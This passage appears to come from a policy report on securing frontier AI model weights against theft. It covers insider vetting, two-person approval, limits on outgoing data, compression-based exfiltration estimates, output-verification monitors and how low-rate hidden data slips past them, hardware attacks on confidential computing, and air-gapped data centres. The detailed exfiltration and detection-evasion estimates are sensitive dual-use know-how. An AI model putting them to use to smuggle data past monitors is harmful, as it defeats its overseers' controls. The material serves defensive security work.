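Competition adds to the risk because a thief can choose among several companies' models. Suppose that five companies have models of similar value. Four of them each face a 5 per cent chance of theft in a given year, and a careless fifth faces 40 per cent. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 51 per cent. If the four careful companies cut their risk to 1 per cent, the total falls only to 42 per cent. If the careless one cuts its risk to 5 per cent instead, the total falls to 23 per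 cent. A legal minimum for security would require the careless company to improve, whereas voluntary efforts mostly come from companies that already take security seriously.

The main drawback of stronger protection is delay. Rosen told the newspaper that it would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access, all of which would slow the companies' work on their models. As a rough guide to the scale, Anthropic's six-week delay is 12 to 23 per cent of the American lead over Chinese models, which Amodei puts at six to twelve months. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of theft by at least that many percentage points.

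That is a demanding target for six weeks' work, but the calculation leaves out several benefits. Better security also protects later models, part of the delay is for alignment, and a theft could harm people far outside the industry. However, American rivals only a few months behind may overtake a company that slows down alone. A rule covering all American companies would reduce this disadvantage, but it would not bind Chinese laboratories.

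Strict security can also make a company harder to supervise. When a company treats its methods as secrets, its researchers publish less and outsiders know less about how its models work. Anthropic and OpenAI have invited outside evaluators in, but thezvi observes that the companies have not shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. A rule that punished every leak without protecting evaluators' access would give companies an excuse to keep them out.

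RAND designed its levels as guidelines, not legal requirements. A law that copied its lists of measures would become outdated, because attackers' abilities change faster than laws. A law could instead specify which attackers a company must be able to stop and require independent testers to check whether it can. Level 3 would be a reasonable starting point, because OpenAI and Anthropic are apparently close to it and its requirements are still practical for an ordinary company. A Level 3 requirement would also catch the careless company in the example above.

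Thiergart expects level 5 to need close cooperation between the laboratories, cloud companies and the government, and considers it an open question whether a company could still serve customers at that level. A government that required level 5 soon would have to share what it knows about foreign intelligence services' methods, and probably provide testers and faster background checks. Without that help, a company could comply only by withholding its best models from customers, which by Lohn's argument would give foreign services another reason to steal them.

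## Which protections for model weights work, and at what cost

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls against organised criminals and insiders. RAND thinks a company could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months. If the law set level 3 as a minimum, companies could now follow this list. Stopping intelligence services would take years and cost far more. Most of the published evidence on the main protections comes from calculations and laboratory tests, not from attacks on real AI companies.

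| Protection | Against outside hackers | Against insiders | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies, fewer people with access | Leaves fewer targets | Leaves fewer possible thieves | Yes |
| Approval by two people | Stops misuse of one stolen account | Stops one person acting alone | Yes |
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down theft over the network | The same, but don't stop a copied disk | Yes, mainly for text |
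| Confidential computing | Protects weights on a hacked server | Helps against administrators, not against someone who can open the machine | Partly |
| Isolated data centres | Block remote access | Help only with guards and two-person rules | For running finished models |
| Hardware and supplier checks | Catch some tampering | Catch some tampering by suppliers' staff | Partly |

### Fewer copies, fewer people and two approvals

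Every copy of the weights needs guarding. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some researchers still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops, though she expected companies to confine the weights to data centres. Training creates more copies, because companies periodically save checkpoints of the unfinished model so that they can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, and that existing security standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoints.

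Cutting the number of people with access to the weights greatly reduces the risk of theft, even if nobody can tell who is disloyal. Dean's supplement to AI 2027 assumed about one leaker for every 100 employees with privileged access by the end of 2026. At that rate, a company that lets 2,000 people copy its weights almost certainly has a leaker. With 50 people the chance is 39 per cent, and with ten it is about 10 per cent. Hackers also have fewer accounts to steal. The drawback is mostly inconvenience, since researchers who used to open the file themselves must work through a program that doesn't let them copy it.

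The next step is to require two people to approve any operation that could move or expose the weights. A company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither half works alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of requirements for level 5, would require at least one of the two to come from a small group of specially vetted custodians. If one employee in 100 is a leaker and the company picks the second approver at random, a leaker will get another leaker only about once in 100 requests. If employees choose their own partners, two conspirators will choose each other, so it helps to rotate the duty.

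Requiring two approvals also stops a hacker who has stolen one employee's password, but not one who exploits a software flaw to bypass the approval system.

Insider programmes are meant to identify disloyal or vulnerable employees before they cause harm. The draft standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and for the top two levels the company also interviews the employee and their references. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, employees must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and custodians also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

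No one knows how many spies such checks would catch. Private employers can use only the records the law lets them access, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a determined state. They also say that privacy laws in California and Illinois may hinder staff monitoring. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that monitoring tools made for ordinary offices may not keep up with the amount of data AI systems move, and that shutting down a suspicious cluster wastes expensive computing time.

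These protections might not have stopped Linwei Ding at Google, because rules that cover only model weights would not have applied to the documents he copied. Strict entry checks might have exposed him sooner, since a colleague scanned Ding's badge while Ding was in China. The draft standard calls for two interlocking doors, sensors that detect a second person, and more than one proof of identity, so a borrowed badge alone would not be enough to enter.

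### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are large and most of a model's answers are short, so a company can restrict how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. A software limit may fail if an intruder takes over the computer that enforces it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want a hardware limit, which works even if nobody notices the intruder because the connection physically cannot carry more than a set amount of data per second.

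If a company limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte a second, a 2-terabyte file takes about 23 days to leave. Whether the company can work within that limit depends on its traffic. A service that sends out 10 billion tokens a day, at 4 bytes each, emits 40 gigabytes, or less than half a megabyte a second on average, which leaves room for busy hours. An intruder who hid the file in that volume of answers would need at least 50 days, even if stolen data replaced all the text meant for customers. At a trillion tokens a day, the service emits 4 terabytes, and the same theft would take half a day.

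A large company could divide the bigger service among 100 clusters, each with its own limit of 40 gigabytes a day. An intruder in one cluster would again need 50 days to copy the file of weights. But an intruder in all 100 could copy a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in half a day, so dividing the service helps only if each cluster requires a separate break-in.

Real thieves would have to be more discreet than this. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models an attack on a service with about 100 million daily users. The thief controls 200,000 of the accounts and can hide stolen data in a tenth of what the service sends them. The stolen model has 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes. The times in the table follow from these assumptions, and the last column also assumes that the thief first compresses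 the file to 1/32 of its size.

| What an average user receives each day | Hidden data per day | Time for the full file | Time after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

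Sound and video matter more than anything else in the table. A company can reduce the risk they pose by physically separating the machines that hold a language model's weights from those that produce speech and pictures, so that only text crosses the limited connection.

Compression is the other large factor. Companies already compress models to run them cheaply, but a thief can compress much further because the stolen copy doesn't have to work until the thief has unpacked and retrained it. Brown and colleagues tested this on a small model with 1.5 billion weights. They reduced each weight from 16 bits to an average of 1.15, which shrank the model to about a fourteenth of its original size, then repaired it with a little further training. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. When compressed to a twenty-eighth of its original size, it scored 48.4 per cent.

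A model with 7 billion weights did worse. Its score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 per cent when it was compressed to about a seventh of its size, although it also got much less repair training. Brown and colleagues think that larger models may be easier to compress, and suggest that a factor of 160 might be possible for one with 70 billion weights. But they measured only how closely that model's unpacked weights resembled the originals, not how well it worked. Nobody has shown how such compression affects a frontier model.

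Many companies already store each weight in one byte or less, so a thief can compress the weights less. If the 2-terabyte file in the first example uses one byte per weight, compressing each weight to 1.15 bits would shrink the file about sevenfold, cutting the 23 days to a little over three and the 50 days to about seven.

Slowing a theft helps only if someone notices it in time. If a company has a 5 per cent chance each day of detecting the intruder, it has a 92 per cent chance over 50 days but only a 30 per cent chance over seven. With a daily chance of 0.1 per cent, which Brown and colleagues assume, the chance over 50 days is only 5 per cent. A limit on outgoing data is therefore most useful for a large model with a modest output of text, at a company that monitors its network well and has blocked the other ways to take the weights out. It does little to protect a small model or a service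 that sends out huge volumes of text, and it doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

### Hidden data and marked weights

A company can tighten the limit further by checking that the answers it sends out came from the model. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but a computer generates its random numbers from a starting number, the seed. Someone with the same model, question and seed can therefore recreate the answer almost exactly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording every seed and having a separate, trusted server recreate a random sample of the answers. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, so it would differ from the recreated version.

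Answers with no hidden data also differ slightly from the recreated ones, because chips round numbers differently depending on how busy they are. The method estimates how likely each difference is to come from rounding and flags the unlikely ones. To avoid being flagged, an intruder can hide data only in the small differences that rounding could have caused. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, this left less than 0.5 per cent of the original capacity for hidden data. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

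Checking requires a moderate amount of extra computing. The checking server needs to check only a sample, and it can process a whole answer at once, which is typically three to ten times as fast as writing it token by token. The system also reveals ordinary software faults. But Rinberg and colleagues give the false alarm rate as below 1 in 100 in one place and 1 in 10,000 in another, a large difference for a service with millions of customers.

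*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a newer method that reduces that problem. The company sets the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm, and that limit holds however long the system runs. The method quickly caught intruders who ignored the seed, but some who accounted for it and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for at least 250 answers.

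At 0.03 bits per token, a service that generates 10 billion tokens a day would leak about 38 megabytes a day, and the 2-terabyte file would take nearly 150 years to leak. At a trillion tokens a day, it would take about a year and a half. The method protects large weight files well but gives almost no protection to short secrets such as a 256-bit encryption key, which would fit into fewer than 9,000 tokens, the length of a few long answers. It also requires a checking server that hasn't been compromised, records that an intruder can't alter, and no other route for data to leave the network.

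Brown and colleagues tested three ways of changing the weights themselves. One, training a model to be harder to compress, made only a 3 to 10 per cent difference. Another was to continually rearrange the weights so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. This looked weaker once the team found a way to undo the rearrangement for a single layer, though rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

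The third was a hidden mark that records when and where the company stored a particular copy. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second. The mark survived a short period of further training, but nobody deliberately tried to remove it. It could show which data centre or employee a stolen copy came from, though it doesn't prevent theft. In the incentive model, it might raise the chance of identifying the thief. That should worry a company that plans to sell a stolen model more than an intelligence service that never lets anyone else see it.

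### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing also keeps the weights encrypted in memory and shields them from the machine's operator. The hardware measures the software it is about to run and signs the result with a secret key built in at the factory, a step called attestation. A separate server releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the signature is genuine and the software is on an approved list.

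Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that when a company runs a model for customers, confidential computing can protect both the customers' data and the model. It helps protect weights most when they are in someone else's data centre. A hacker who takes over the server, or an administrator at the cloud company, sees only encrypted data. It doesn't protect against employees who can add their own program to the approved list, unless a second person has to approve the change.

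Physical attacks are the main weakness. In September 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham presented Battering RAM, a device costing about $50 that defeated the memory encryption of Intel and AMD server processors. A month later, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix presented TEE.fail, which worked on newer servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. It recovered attestation keys, which let an unprotected machine pass as a protected one and also undermined the protection of Nvidia's AI chips. Both attacks required physical access to the server, which the manufacturers don't promise to protect against.

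In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues noted that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, so a weakness in the processor can expose the AI chip. They want AI chips that control their own memory, encrypt everything they send to other chips, and detect or resist tampering. They also warn that an intruder might combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to get data out. One remedy is to approve only fixed sequences of operations, but this makes it harder to change how a model runs.

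Companies can make remote theft harder now by using the security features already in their chips. A data centre still needs guards and locked racks, because someone who can open the machines may get around the encryption. Better chips will take years, since manufacturers must build such features into the design before production starts. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that suitable chips will arrive in time.

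### Isolated data centres

An air-gapped data centre has no connection to the outside, which removes the usual route for hackers. An intruder then needs an insider, a tampered component or physical access. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group that wrote the draft standard, has produced the most detailed plan for such a site. It was founded in March 2025, and its technical group has about 100 security specialists, including engineers from frontier AI companies.

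Its design has two layers. The company's research network has no outside connections. It can link several buildings through encrypted lines, each with two encryption devices from different suppliers in case one has a flaw. Inside that network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves". Each enclave occupies a single building, runs only tested and signed code, and has a hardware limit on outgoing data. Any transfer above that limit has to leave on an encrypted disk, under guard.

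The buildings would resemble the rooms where American agencies handle secret intelligence, with no wireless devices and, where safety rules permit, no windows. At least two fully vetted people would have to be present at all times, and everyone else would need an escort. Eavesdroppers can sometimes reconstruct data from escaping radio signals, so metal shielding around the racks would weaken those signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion.

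Model weights may not need perfect shielding. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) study of how inspectors could monitor another party's data centre, found that tolerating leaks of a few kilobits a second makes protection much cheaper. At 5 kilobits a second, a 2-terabyte weight file would take about a century to leak, while a 100-kilobyte description of a training method would take less than three minutes. A company that also wants to keep its methods secret therefore needs considerably more shielding than one protecting only its weights.

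The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives the target as three to six months. Such a quick change would be possible only if construction, chip orders and staff training began years earlier. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* similarly argues that, for data centres in general, building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper.

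The SL5 Task Force is building mock level 5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page for applicants to a research training programme. The group plans to test the data centres physically and measure how productive researchers are behind an air gap. Those measurements would be valuable because the main objection to isolation is that it makes researchers less productive, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much.

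RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a narrower design for level 5 sites, which RAND thinks companies or governments could build today. These sites run finished models but don't train new ones. They use links that can physically carry data in only one direction (data diodes) and mathematical proofs that the most important components behave as intended. The software stays fixed and few people may enter. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency services and pilot projects, but accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use.

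It would be hard to run a popular chatbot under either design. The Task Force has in mind a company whose models do most of its AI research and are worth more in internal use than on sale. Those internal models are also the most likely target for a thief. Isolation is therefore more practical than it first appears, because a company could isolate them and keep selling older models from ordinary data centres.

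### Checks on hardware and suppliers

An attacker who tampers with a chip or network device before delivery may be able to bypass all the protections described so far. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to keep a list of suppliers ranked by importance, extend security requirements to the suppliers' own suppliers, and examine critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, the company would test a sample to check that the chips block the server from accessing their memory and reject unsigned software.

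Testing a sample of chips usually finds a fault that affects every chip, but it can easily miss a few altered ones. If a company tests 500 of 100,000 chips and a spy has altered ten, the sample has about a 5 per cent chance of including any of them. Testing every chip would be slow, and some tests damage what they examine. Buying from several suppliers limits the harm from any one of them, but the most advanced AI chips come from very few factories. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to bring the whole supply chain to the United States, so companies would need other safeguards that still work if a component is bad.

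The same problem affects data. Text or code from outside may contain material that makes a model misbehave, possibly by helping an intruder. Under the draft standard, all of it would stay in a separate area until software, and sometimes a person, had checked it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available checks are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

Supplier checks mainly guard against outsiders, though they can also catch a disloyal employee at a chip maker or shipping company. Many of these checks can be used now, but standards for AI data centres are only starting to appear. NIST, the American standards agency, put both the Task Force's draft and RAND's level 3 work on a workshop agenda (NIST, 2026).

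### Steps that need government help

Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 study, argues in a separate essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that companies will not reach security level 5 alone. Some of what they need exists only inside government. American agencies have tamper-detection technology that they have been reluctant to share, and Nevo wants them to license or release it. The draft standard also mentions encryption devices that only the government and its contractors can buy.

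Agencies can also help vet job applicants in ways that an employer can't, but the law may have to change first. Nevo points to the nuclear power industry as a precedent. He also wants the intelligence services to warn companies about planned thefts and to test the companies' defences every quarter by attacking them with undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and borrowed employee credentials.

The largest cost is the data centre. Nevo proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites that run models, and finally full-scale facilities that the government would own and operate with private partners. He puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars but doesn't say how much of that an ordinary data centre of the same size would cost. IAPS reports that American companies plan to invest hundreds of billions a year, mostly in AI data centres, so the sum is large but not out of proportion to that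 spending.

In RAND's study of research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect that some of the strictest measures would need government support and years of preparation. Government involvement would also mean that someone outside the company judges its security. Under the draft standard, a company's own security chief certifies its buildings, and the Task Force is unsure how much that certificate would be worth.

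### What the protections cost

Deleting spare copies, requiring two approvals, marking the weights and limiting outgoing text should cost a frontier company little compared with training a model, so it could adopt them without much debate. These measures would also help against the less capable thieves who account for most recorded incidents. Measures that change how people work are harder to decide on.

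Research would slow down most inside the enclaves. The draft standard bans interactive programming there, so a researcher can't try an idea, look at the result and change a line. All code must pass tests and be signed before it runs. The Task Force tries to limit the slowdown by letting experiments that don't need the protected weights run elsewhere on the isolated network, with less review. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites normally exchange far more data than the limits allow. Couriers could carry disks between them once a day, but the Task Force calls this speculative.

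Serving customers would also become less efficient. A company might have to remove the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, keep speech and video on separate machines, and use some computing power to check answers. It could not freely move a model to whichever data centre had spare chips. A company already short of chips would lose sales as it lost capacity, which gives it a reason to set the limits too loosely.

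Foreign-born employees would carry much of the personal burden, and Thiergart thinks the companies depend heavily on them. An engineer with parents in Shanghai has more foreign contacts to report and more travel to explain than a colleague from Ohio. The draft standard does not exclude foreigners, but it leaves open how to vet them to an equal standard.

If companies handle this badly, they could lose secrets as well as talent. An engineer who leaves because of suspicion takes years of knowledge, perhaps to a Chinese competitor, and limits on outgoing data can't prevent that. Rules based on a person's job and access are therefore safer than rules based on citizenship. Thiergart also doubts that many engineers would move to a remote desert site, which is one reason the Task Force's network includes secure offices in cities such as San Francisco.

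Outside researchers would lose access too. Some of the most useful safety research examines a model's internals, and the draft standard would require that work to be done in an enclave. Visiting scientists would need an escort and approval for every program they run. Companies could reduce the loss by running approved experiments for visitors and releasing the results, or by offering an older model under looser rules. But outsiders limited to approved experiments would be less likely to find problems that the company has missed or would prefer not to publish.
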